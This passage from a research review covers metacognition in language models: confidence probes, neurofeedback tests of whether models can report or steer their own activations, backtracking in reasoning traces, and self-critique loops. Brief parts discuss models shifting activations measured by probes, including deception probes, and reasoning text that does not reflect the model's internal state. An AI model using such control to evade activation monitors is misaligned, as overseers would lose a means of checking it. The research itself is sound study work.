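The evidence that models use different components to answer and to evaluate their answers is mixed. The arithmetic models compute and check mainly in different layers. *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traced inflated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small set of feed-forward blocks and attention heads, mostly in the middle and later layers. Intervening on ten of them reduced one model's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. But the interventions were made while the model was rating a finished answer, so they don't test whether answering also needs these components. Calibration error can also fall because a model that is usually wrong starts giving uniformly low ratings. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied eight models and found that uncertainty arises in the same parts that determine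 whether the answer is factually right.

The evidence for different representations is stronger. Activations at the post-answer token predict verbal confidence and verdicts much better than token probabilities do, and the effects of swapping them show that Gemma uses at least some of this information. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) suggests that doubt has its own representation. A small group of features pushes the model towards words of uncertainty, and the model expresses certainty when those features are weak. A default of certainty would also help explain why Gemma accepts so many of its errors. These studies mostly don't test whether the stored evaluation separates right from wrong answers of equal probability. The comparison of two answers to the same question in the looped models comes closest to such a test.

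The evidence that a model's evaluation and answer can be changed separately covers only one direction. Researchers can change a model's rating while its answer stays the same, although in the stored-confidence experiments the answer was already fixed in the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steering changed how often Gemma abstained far more than it changed accuracy. None of these experiments changes the answer while leaving the evaluation intact.

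Evaluation may be a different computation over the same knowledge. Kumaran and colleagues compare answering to recall and evaluation to recognition. A person who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested name is wrong. The flagged errors fit this account, because answer probability didn't predict them, but they also fit a single process that continues after the answer. The arithmetic models provide a clearer case. Adding two numbers and comparing two written numbers are different computations, and they fail on different problems. Because these computations are separate, the check misses errors that the model has the knowledge to detect.

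## Can a model report and change its own activations? Neurofeedback experiments

In the experiments so far, researchers read a model's activations with probes or changed them by steering. A model with a meta level should itself be able to report some of its network's states (monitoring) and shift them towards a goal (control). Neuroscientists use neurofeedback to test similar abilities in people.

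### Neurofeedback in people

In neurofeedback, a person tries to change a live score computed from their own brain activity. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who looks at pictures of scary spiders while a screen shows a fear score. The person may use any mental strategy to lower the score, such as imagining lovely spiders.

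In a stricter version, the experimenters don't reveal how they calculate the score. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. A participant sees a face and a circle, and tries to make the circle as large as possible. A classifier trained to predict how much the participant likes a face from their brain activity sets the circle's size. Because the face on the screen stays the same, only a change in brain activity can enlarge the circle. The participant learns to do this by trial and error, and the experimenters then check whether the participant finds neutral faces more attractive than before.

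This training takes hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change. In the experiments on language models, the weights stay fixed, so a model can learn only from its prompt.

### Sentences labelled with the model's own activations

Ji-An and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on short first-person descriptions of moral or immoral behaviour. For each sentence, they averaged one layer's activations over the sentence's tokens to get a vector h, then projected it onto a chosen direction w:

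a = w·h.

They labelled the sentence 1 if a was above the median and 0 if it was below. The prompt contained up to 256 labelled sentences and described the label as a score of the activation of the model's "brain". It never named the direction, so the model had to infer it from the examples. There were three tasks:

- *Reporting*: the model sees a new sentence and predicts its label.
- *Explicit control*: the model writes a new sentence that should earn a given label.
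- *Implicit control*: the model gets the same instruction, but the researchers insert a randomly chosen sentence as its reply and measure the activations on that.

One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. Most of these had no clear meaning. The models were best at reporting and controlling their activations along the moral direction, and they did better on components with more variation than on those with less. Their reports were much less accurate than a simple classifier with full access to the activations. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control, and close to zero in the early layers.

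Ji-An and colleagues measured how selective the control was by dividing the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the components. This ratio, the *control precision*, is 1.5 if an instruction shifts the target by 0.6 standard deviations and the average component by 0.4. It was above 1 on average for components 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. They conclude that a model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, far fewer than its activations have.

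That estimate is rough, since a precision of 1 means only that the target moved as much as the average component. Prompts that targeted an early component also usually shifted it less than prompts that targeted some other direction did, which suggests that the control wasn't very specific.

A more basic problem with the reporting task is that a rule about sentences can predict the labels, because the sentence largely determines the activations. If moral sentences tend to get a 1, the model can just judge whether the new sentence is moral. Ji-An and colleagues don't claim that the task shows more than ordinary learning from examples in a prompt.

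### Changing the hidden state and keeping the text

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*. They gave models questions that came with a false suggestion, for example that the capital of France is New York according to the Encyclopedia Britannica. "Paris" and "New York" then compete while the model reasons.

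To measure how strongly the model represents Paris, the researchers take a vector from its reasoning and copy it into a separate run, in place of the last word of "Sure, I'll tell you about x". The vector scores 1 if the text that follows mentions Paris and 0 otherwise. The *belief dominance* of Paris is the average score over the tokens and layers of the reasoning.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance values into low, middle and high. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B each saw 30 questions labelled with these levels and predicted the levels for 810 others, without answering the questions. The models were right 42% to 54% of the time. The researchers compare this with a chance rate of 33%, but the levels weren't equally common. Their figures imply that always naming the most common level would have been right about 56% of the time in at least one case. On a measure that weights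 the three levels equally, the models scored 0.40 to 0.46, while random guessing would score about 0.33, so they had some information about the levels. On questions where the two models' levels differed, each model also predicted its own levels better than the other model's.

The more important test kept the text the same. The researchers injected a vector representing the false answer into Gemma's activations as it processed the question. Its predictions changed:

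| Gemma's prediction | Without injection | With the false answer injected |
|---|---|---|
| False answer has high dominance | 17% | 47% |
| False answer has low dominance | 54% | 20% |
| True answer has high dominance | 35% | 23% |
| True answer has low dominance | 48% | 58% |

Llama's predictions shifted similarly, and injecting an unrelated answer had little effect. With labelled examples, the text and the activations change together, so a correct report could depend on either. Here, a rule based only on the words would have given the same prediction both times, so the report must depend on the activations.

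This still doesn't require a second-order process, because a model has access to its text only through its activations. The injected vector may have made the question seem to support New York more strongly, which would change any judgment about the question. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues accept that only an analysis of the mechanism could confirm a second-order process. The injection also tests only whether the state influences the report, not whether the report is accurate. The dominance levels came from earlier runs without the injection, so nobody knows the correct level for the altered question. Finding it would require repeating the reasoning with the same vector injected.

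### Is it the activations or the choice of words?

Aoki and colleagues argue that explicit control has a trivial explanation. A model that has seen kind sentences labelled 1 can write another kind sentence, and its activations will look moral because the text is moral. They say a fair test needs *privileged access*, meaning that the model can use the quantity it must control, but an observer who sees only the text can't infer it.

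They think the objection also applies to implicit control. The model may plan a kind sentence before the researchers insert their own, and traces of this plan may remain in the activations.

Their own design follows the experiment with the faces. A model has to repeat one sentence for 50 turns. After each turn it gets a score from 0 to 100. It has to make the score as high as possible without knowing what it measures. The score comes from a probe that estimates, for example, how likely the sentence is to be positive. A second set of sessions reverses the score, so that 80 becomes 20, and a third shows random numbers. If the model can control the activations behind the score, the probe's output should end up higher in the first set than in the second.

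Aoki and colleagues made 120 comparisons across four models, three collections of sentences, five layers and two measures (the probe's output and the model's own judgment of the sentence). In 45 of them, the difference was significant and in the right direction, but it was always small (less than 0.5 on a standardised scale). Of the 45, 24 came from the sentiment sentences and 19 came from one model, Qwen3-8B. In the middle layer, the probe's output for sentiment sentences rose even when the scores were random. The researchers conclude that the models showed no reliable control, so the earlier successes may not have needed access to activations.

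Forty-five significant results after a correction for multiple tests are too many to be chance, so something shifted the activations, though not necessarily the model's control over them. Suppose the probe gives a neutral sentence a 60% chance of being positive. The model then sees a score of 60 in the first set of sessions and 40 in the second. If higher scores act like praise and make the representation of the conversation more positive, the activations in the two sets will diverge in the predicted direction. One would expect this effect most when the probe measures sentiment.

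### Separating the writer from the subject

Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations against each other in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. The *subject* is the model whose activations produce the score. The *writer* is the model that writes the sentences, sees the score after each one, and tries to raise or lower it. The table shows which explanations could account for a change in the score under each arrangement.

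| Explanation | Subject writes | Another model writes | Sentence is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer learns from the scores which sentences work | Possible | Possible | Ruled out |
| The subject uses access to its own activations to choose sentences | Possible | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| The subject changes how it processes a sentence, whoever wrote it | Possible | Possible | Possible |

In the first experiment, each of five models wrote for all five subjects, including itself. The experiment used 42 kinds of score. Most were designed to be hard to guess from the text, such as how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next. On each scale, 100 points covered nearly the whole range found in ordinary sentences.

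After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, compared with sessions that showed random scores. The other three models stayed within one point of zero. To find out whether access to their own activations had helped, Baldelli and colleagues used the results for pairs of different models to predict how far each model should move its own score:

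predicted effect = average effect + writer's skill + subject's susceptibility.

Suppose the average effect is 6 points, a model moves other models' scores by 10 points more than the average writer, and other writers move its scores by 2 points more than average. The model should then move its own score by 18 points, the sum of the three. If it moved it by 25, the extra 7 would be evidence that it had used its own activations to choose sentences. No model had a significant excess. Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores about as well as their own, so they seem to have learned from the scores which sentences worked.

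In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the reply of ten models for 30 turns, so the models couldn't choose any words. They again subtracted the results of sessions with random scores to remove the effects of the instructions and of a growing conversation. They then compared sessions where the goal was a high score with sessions where it was a low score. Qwen3.5-27B had the largest gap, at 1.8 points, followed by Qwen3.6-27B with 1.1 and Gemma-4-31B with 0.4. The other seven models had gaps of at most 0.2 points either way. Qwen3.5-27B's gap is about 0.9 points in each direction, compared with 11 points when it could write its own sentences.

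Baldelli and colleagues conclude that choosing the text explains at least part of the earlier success, as Aoki and colleagues suspected, but that a few models also have a small amount of real control. Their evidence for this control is better than the 45 significant results because it averages over many kinds of score, most of them unrelated to sentiment. They can't exclude the possibility that random scores affect a model differently when it is trying to raise the score than when it is trying to lower it, which matters because the effects are so small. They also don't know how the displayed scores change the activations. When the scores came from probes that detect deception and similar properties, only one model showed control without written reasoning, and on average no model lowered the scores.

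### Thinking about aquariums while copying a sentence

Neurofeedback is hard for a model because it must find out what to change as well as change it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) named the target, so the models didn't have to find it. Lindsey told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not thinking about it, and measured how closely the activations on the copied sentence matched a vector for that word.

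All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it. When told not to, they still represented it slightly above the baseline. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase had much weaker effects or none. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation faded to the baseline by the final layer, so it had essentially no effect on the output.

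*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* (2026) repeated the test on 14 open-weight models with 0.27 to 235 billion parameters and found the effect in all of them. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, found it in another set of 25 models. Nearly all of these could also adjust the strength of a word's representation when told to think about the word "at intensity" 1 to 4 out of 4. Models could also place the representation at a chosen part of the sentence, most reliably the end. Telling them not to think about the word mostly returned the representation to its level without any instruction, and seldom pushed it lower.

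No model could confine the word to a particular layer on request. Kowalski and colleagues point out that the control works best in the deeper half of the network and that a layer can't affect the layers before it. Models appear to develop this control without specific training. In two Olmo models, a combined score for control rose from between 0.09 and 0.23 early in training to about 0.4 at the end.

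Researchers disagree about how much metacognition this takes. Lindsey says the mechanism may not need introspection and probably resembles the one a model uses to talk about a subject. For example, the instruction might mark the coming sentence as worth attention, so that attention heads bring in information about the named word. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* favours this explanation over metacognition because even the smallest models show the effect and there is no clear trend with size. The explanation is plausible, but the argument from size is weak because nobody has shown that metacognition must grow with the number of parameters. Attention could also be how a real meta level exerts control.

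### How far this resembles control of thinking

In Nelson and Narens's framework, the exam student notices that she hasn't learned an item well enough and changes how she studies in order to learn it better. A model asked to think about aquariums also changes its internal processing, and can do so without changing its output. But the instruction alone is enough to produce the change, and the model doesn't have to detect anything about its own state first. This is closer to control without feedback, like Nelson and Narens's heating system on a timer. Neurofeedback experiments do give the model feedback on its internal state, but the researchers' probe does the monitoring.

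Kowalski and colleagues asked Gemma 3 27B to factor polynomials while thinking about an unrelated concept. The concept was present in the activations at all but perhaps the hardest level, and Gemma's accuracy was the same as without the instruction, ranging from 96% on the easiest problems to 11% on the hardest. A model's ability to hold an unrelated concept in its activations during a task is therefore not evidence that it can correct its work on the task.

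Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found something closer to purposeful control. They told Llama whether to trust the user or its own knowledge if the two conflicted, then measured the conflict by how strongly and evenly Llama represented both answers. When told to trust the user, Llama adopted the false suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. When told to trust itself, it did so in 11% and 7%, respectively. Llama followed the instruction more often when the conflict was greater, as it would if it detected the conflict and applied the rule. But a first-order process could produce the same pattern, because when two answers are almost equally strong, even a small effect of the instruction can decide between them.

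A more direct test would use a probe that detects errors in the task and check whether a model that lowers the probe's score also gives better answers. Yuan and colleagues barely improved accuracy by subtracting such an error direction from the activations, so a model could learn to lower the score without fixing its mistakes.

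## Checking and backtracking in written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out its working, called a *trace*, before it gives a final answer. The trace often runs to thousands of tokens. Every layer at later positions can use what the model has already written, so the model can return to an earlier line, find a mistake and abandon that line. If a standard transformer has a meta level without added parts, the trace is an obvious place to look for it.

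### An annotated trace

Suppose a user asks how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A model might write this (the trace is invented):

| Line | Text | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. | Object level |
| 2 | So the answer is 53. | Object level: a candidate answer |
| 3 | Wait, let me check that. | Announces a check |
| 4 | 15 is a multiple of both, so I counted it twice. | Monitoring: finds an error |
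| 5 | I should subtract the overlap. | Control: changes the method |
| 6 | There are 6 multiples of 15, so the answer is 47. | Object level |
| 7 | Checking again: 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. | Monitoring: confirms the answer |
| 8 | The answer is 47. | Control: stops |

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) similarly distinguishes reflection, which can indicate that a path is wrong, from backtracking, which returns to an earlier point and tries another path.

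Line 3 does not prove monitoring or control. The model could have continued "33 + 20 is 53, so the answer is 53", repeating the addition and missing the double counting. A model trained on traces that often contain "wait" may write the word after any candidate answer. The word would be evidence of monitoring if it appeared more often after wrong lines than after right ones of similar difficulty. There would be evidence of control if the next steps depended on what the check found.

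Even a full written check can have almost no effect on a model's answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) gives an example in which altering a verification step written by Nemotron3-Nano changed the model's confidence in its answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

### Habits that help training succeed

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained two models of the same size on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Both models started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%.

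Before this training, Qwen checked its results and backtracked far more often than Llama. To test whether this mattered, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that included checking and backtracking. Llama then improved about as much as Qwen. Examples with empty reasoning, or with filler text of the same length, left Llama at 30% to 35%, so longer output alone doesn't explain the gain.

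Examples that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones. A failed attempt can still contain accurate checks, such as noticing that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high, so Llama may have learned to check accurately as well as to act on its checks. Countdown also makes checking easy, because the prompt states the target and the model only has to compare its result with it. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing verdicts such as "too high" and tried combinations until one worked. Counting phrases like "let me check" would suggest that it checked less, even if it still compared each result with the target.

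### Where backtracking comes from

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied a reasoning model made by training Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, to imitate a larger model's reasoning traces. They fed the reasoning model's traces to the base model and collected its activations about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then computed a steering vector as the difference between these activations and the overall average.

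When Ward and colleagues added a vector built from the base model's activations to the reasoning model, the reasoning model backtracked much more. A vector built from the reasoning model's activations had a similar effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, and the base model's vector didn't directly raise the score of the word "wait". Ward and colleagues conclude that training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

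In Nelson and Narens's terms, the base model might already have monitored its reasoning, and training might have added the control. The experiment doesn't establish this, because nobody knows what the vector represents. The vector is active throughout ordinary reasoning and doesn't cleanly predict when the model will backtrack. Ward and colleagues also measured the effect of steering by counting "wait" and "hmm", which has the same weakness as line 3 of the invented trace.

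Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, studied nine pairs of base and reasoning models. They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's traces into categories, usually 5 to 15, and trained a vector for each category to make the base model produce that kind of step. They then built a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model processes it in parallel. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which vector to apply to the base model.

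They measured how much of the difference in accuracy the hybrid makes up:

recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning model − base).

On one set of mathematics problems, a base model scored 61.1%, its hybrid 81.8% and the reasoning model 95.8%, so the hybrid recovered about 60% of the gap between the base and reasoning models. For the four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, recovery averaged about 76%, although the vectors affected only about 5% to 12% of tokens. In two of these models, choosing the category at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has.

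For four models that learned by imitating traces, recovery averaged 11%, and it was about zero for the Llama pair that Ward and colleagues studied. The two results are compatible if imitation training reuses an existing signal as a trigger but changes the skills it triggers. Venhoff and colleagues also acknowledge that their method may be worse at finding vectors for these models.

If a model can learn when to use a skill separately from the skill itself, it could learn to backtrack more often without getting better at detecting errors. The hybrid doesn't show that this happens, because the reasoning model makes the whole decision about when to switch, both assessing the work so far and responding to that assessment. Most of the vectors may also have little to do with checking, since the categories cover every kind of reasoning step.

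Some evidence suggests that reasoning training also improves monitoring. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a probe for correctness worked much better on the same Llama reasoning model than on Llama's ordinary chat version. The chat version wrote shorter solutions, which may explain part of the difference, but the result counts against the idea that reasoning training changes only control.

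### How often a check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. Another model marked each candidate answer in a trace, and the researchers compared each candidate with the next. The answer stayed the same in over 90% of these comparisons, and changed from wrong to right in usually under 2%. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

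These percentages understate the value of checking. Suppose a model's first candidate answer is right on 80 of 100 problems, and the model then checks each answer four times. If the checks correct three of the 20 wrong answers and leave the right ones unchanged, only 3 of 400 checks (0.75%) are corrective, yet the model has fixed 15% of its errors. Most checks of right answers should confirm them, so the share of wrong answers that checking corrects is a better measure of its value.

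Kang and colleagues also left out any error that a model caught before its first candidate answer. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, included checks of intermediate results and found that about 85% to 95% were purely confirmatory. The remaining 5% to 15% could include more corrections than the figure of under 2% suggests, though the two studies define a check differently.

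Both studies found more reflection on easier problems. If doubt triggered the checks, one would expect the opposite. (Checking is also easier on an easy problem, so a model might reasonably do more of it there.)

Training on traces with many checks still helps, mainly by improving the model's first answer. Kang and colleagues trained two models on traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on traces with six candidates rather than one raised scores by 4.05 points on average, of which 3.75 came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. However, they had selected traces in which the correct answer appeared more than six times, so the training data contained many confirmations and probably few corrections.

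Models change strategy less often than they check their work. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) examined over a million traces and found changes of strategy in 6.3% of them. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of traces with a change and 33% of those without. They take this as evidence that changes of strategy reflect unstable reasoning rather than self-correction.

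But a model has more reason to change strategy when it is failing. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro controlled for the problem, the accuracy gap between traces with and without a change shrank from 18 points to 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because even among attempts at the same problem, a model has more reason to change course in those that have gone wrong. On crossword clues, traces with a change were right more often (20% against 10%), but this difference was not significant after similar controls.

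### What the model knows when it keeps checking

A model that keeps confirming a right answer may be unsure of it, or it may have an accurate signal that it doesn't use. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each intermediate answer in a trace was correct. For the Llama reasoning model, the AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic questions. They then stopped each mathematics trace at the first answer that the probe rated at least 85% likely to be right. This reduced token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 88.2%.

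They conclude that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. That fairly describes the wasted tokens, but the waste is less clearly a failure of control, because a model rewarded only for right answers loses nothing by checking an answer to which it assigns an 85% chance of being right. The probe may also partly detect how easy a problem is, rather than whether the answer is correct.

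In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict a model's final answer, right or wrong. On 215 of 522 general-knowledge questions, the probe was at least 90% confident of DeepSeek-R1's final answer throughout the trace. Backtracks, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. Boppana and colleagues say that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large internal shifts, but a roughly twofold difference is much weaker than that claim implies.

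The timing of written reconsiderations was also inconsistent. For DeepSeek-R1 on these questions, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a sudden shift in the probe's prediction. On harder science questions this pattern disappeared, and in another model reconsiderations tended to come before the shifts. Written doubt is therefore some evidence of how settled the answer is overall, but much weaker evidence of when the model changed its mind.

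Steering provides better evidence that a confidence signal influences backtracking. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models. Between 84% and 89% of the models' reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, which the model stated about five to nine times. After each candidate answer, they had the model rate its confidence from 0 to 9, and they built a vector from the difference between activations with high and low ratings.

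Cheng and colleagues added this vector right after a candidate answer. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards confidence lowered the probability that a word like "wait" came next by 22 percentage points, and steering towards doubt raised it by 36. When they kept steering for the rest of the trace, the models wrote on average 1,323 fewer tokens and 4.18 fewer candidates when steered towards confidence, and about 2,500 more tokens and 4.75 more candidates when steered towards doubt. Accuracy changed little.

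Another vector came from the difference between final candidates, where the model stopped, and earlier ones, where it continued. It changed backtracking about as strongly as the confidence vector but had far less effect on the confidence ratings. Ratings differed by 0.6 to 1.2 points between steering up and steering down, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 points for the confidence vector. Control can therefore change while reported confidence stays nearly the same.

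Whether the confidence vector carries monitoring in the full sense depends on what the ratings measure. Kumaran's experiments on abstention suggested that verbal confidence partly reflects a readiness to commit to an answer, and a vector for that readiness would make a model stop sooner. It would be useful to test whether the signal, without steering, makes models stop more readily at correct candidate answers than at wrong ones on the same problem.

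### A feedback path, or more of the same text?

One interpretation is that the written trace provides feedback that a single forward pass lacks. In the invented example, writing down the answer 53 gives the model something to check and correct. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this feedback matters more than putting the reasoning into words. It describes models that reason in internal vectors instead of text. In 32% of cases, these models settled on one answer and then switched to another, and they were more accurate in those cases.

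Feedback seems to help most when it brings in new information, such as the output of a failed command, which a model doesn't get from rereading its own algebra. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that solve tasks by typing commands into a computer and reading the results. They replayed each agent's commands up to its first complete solution and tested whether that solution worked. The agents checked 99.5% of these solutions, detected 61% of the wrong ones and repaired 49% of the errors they detected, so they fixed roughly 30% of their wrong solutions. Accuracy rose by 25.4 points between the first solution and the last, far more than in the mathematics traces.

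The other reading is that a trace is just more object-level text. The model chooses "wait" as it chooses any other token, in one forward pass, and the trace may not contain the reasons for that choice. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) supports this reading with an experiment in which the model continued the same nearly finished traces with and without extra text inserted in the prompt. With 16,000 extra tokens, the share of continuations containing "wait" fell from 11% to 5%, and the share that ended the reasoning rose from 21% to 46%.

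A model can also carry forward a mistake from earlier text. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports that when a reasoning trace contradicted the evidence in the prompt, Qwen3-14B followed the trace in 72.2% of cases, and in 73.6% when told to verify it. When the model reasoned from scratch, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of cases. It could read the evidence in every condition, so access to the evidence was not enough to make it check the trace effectively.

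Both readings can be partly right, since the text can carry the content of a check while hidden activations determine whether the check starts and when it ends. To test how much the text contributes, an experimenter could replace line 4 of the invented trace with "15 is a multiple of both, but I counted it only once" and see whether the model still subtracts the overlap.

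## Asking the same model to review its own answer

In a *reflection scaffold*, a program decides when the model checks its work, whereas in a written reasoning trace the model decides for itself. The program calls a language model once to generate an answer, again to critique it, and a third time to revise it using the critique. It repeats the critique and revision until a stopping rule is met. Monitoring and control therefore happen in separate steps, although the same model usually performs both.

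### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, use one model, without extra training, for every call:

1. *Generate.* The model receives the task and writes a draft.
2. *Critique.* The model receives the task, the latest draft and some examples of useful feedback, and writes feedback of its own.
3. *Stop or continue.* The program stops after a set number of rounds (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a score.
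4. *Revise.* Otherwise, the model receives the task with all earlier drafts and feedback, and writes a new draft. The program then returns to the critique.

For example, a model wrote code that added the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model described this as slow and suggested the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

Having a model critique and revise its own answer helped most with quality and coverage. GPT-4's score rose from 15% to 45% when the task was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, but only from 92.9% to 93.1% on mathematics problems. ChatGPT's feedback on these problems was "everything looks good" 94% of the time, although about 25% of its answers were wrong. Even if the remaining 6% of its feedback all concerned wrong answers, ChatGPT must have approved at least three-quarters of its errors. When an outside source indicated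 which answers were wrong, the gain on mathematics problems exceeded five points.

Madaan and colleagues also examined 35 failures by hand. They blamed the feedback in 94% of them, because it either put the error in the wrong place (33%) or suggested an unsuitable fix (61%). In the other 6%, the model carried out good feedback badly. But choosing a fix is closer to control than to monitoring, so these figures don't show that the model failed to detect the error in 94% of cases.

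### Reflexion

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) adds information from the task itself. An *actor* attempts the task and an *evaluator* scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a *self-reflection* call produces a note on what went wrong and what to try next. The program usually keeps the last one to three notes, and the actor reads them before trying again.

In a text game, an agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, went to the wrong desk and tried to use a lamp that wasn't there. It then wrote a note that the lamp was on desk 1, and its next attempt succeeded. A simple rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent eventually completed 130 of 134 tasks.

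| | Self-Refine | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| Source of monitoring information | The model's own critique | Usually the correct answer, events in the game, or the results of running tests |
| What carries out control | A call that revises the draft | A call that writes advice, then a new attempt by the actor |
| What ends the loop | A limit on rounds, or a stop signal in the critique | A pass from the evaluator, or a limit on attempts |

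For programming tasks, the model writes up to six tests and a computer runs them. Shinn and colleagues tested versions of this system with parts removed on 50 hard Rust programming problems. GPT-4 alone solved 60%, and the full system solved 68%. With reflection but no tests, accuracy fell to 52%, because the model couldn't tell whether its code worked and kept editing code that did. With tests but no written reflection, accuracy stayed at 60%. This is what one would expect if the system needs both monitoring and control, but the rise to 68% and the fall to 52% each amount to only four problems.

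Tests can also mislead when the model writes them itself, even though running them shows reliably whether a program passes. On one set of Python problems, 1.4% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion raised accuracy from 80% to 91%. On another set, 16.3% of the passing programs were wrong, and accuracy fell from 80% to 77%.

### The dispute over review without outside feedback

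Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, objected that some reported gains depended on access to the correct answers. Reflexion, for instance, used the correct answers to general-knowledge questions to decide whether the model should try again. This method retries only wrong answers, so it can't replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with and without the correct answers. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 answered 95.5% correctly at first. Its accuracy rose to 97.5% with the answers available, but without them it fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answers and fell to 38.1% after one review without them.

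The rise to 89.7% requires little ability to reflect. Each question has five options, so a model that started at 75.8% and guessed among the untried options on the questions it got wrong would reach about 88% after two more attempts.

A weak first prompt can also make a review seem more useful than it is. When ChatGPT had to write a sentence that included given concepts, Self-Refine had raised its score from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, and the model scored 81.8% before any review. Reviewing that answer lowered the score to 75.1%.

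Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed research up to May 2024 and raised the objection more generally. They argue that a fair test must start from the best answer the model can give with the same information. By that standard, they found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers reliably improved them on general tasks. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering, such as listing politicians born in New York, where each name can be checked separately. They also found that review works when reliable outside feedback is available or when developers train models for it on a large scale.

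These findings concern old models, and later results are mixed. In the trivia experiment with Gemma 3 27B, accuracy rose by almost four points. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on causal inference.

Some of Zhang's gains would fail the test that Kamoi and colleagues propose. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but an older Llama model of the same size had scored 71% on its first attempt in another study, so 17.4% was clearly not the best Llama 3.1 8B could do. A score can also stay the same because the review changes nothing. OLMo 3 7B had 533 right answers both before and after review. Its reviews led the program to keep all 1,301 answers that were in a readable format, including 768 wrong ones.

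### Repairing 12 answers and spoiling 9

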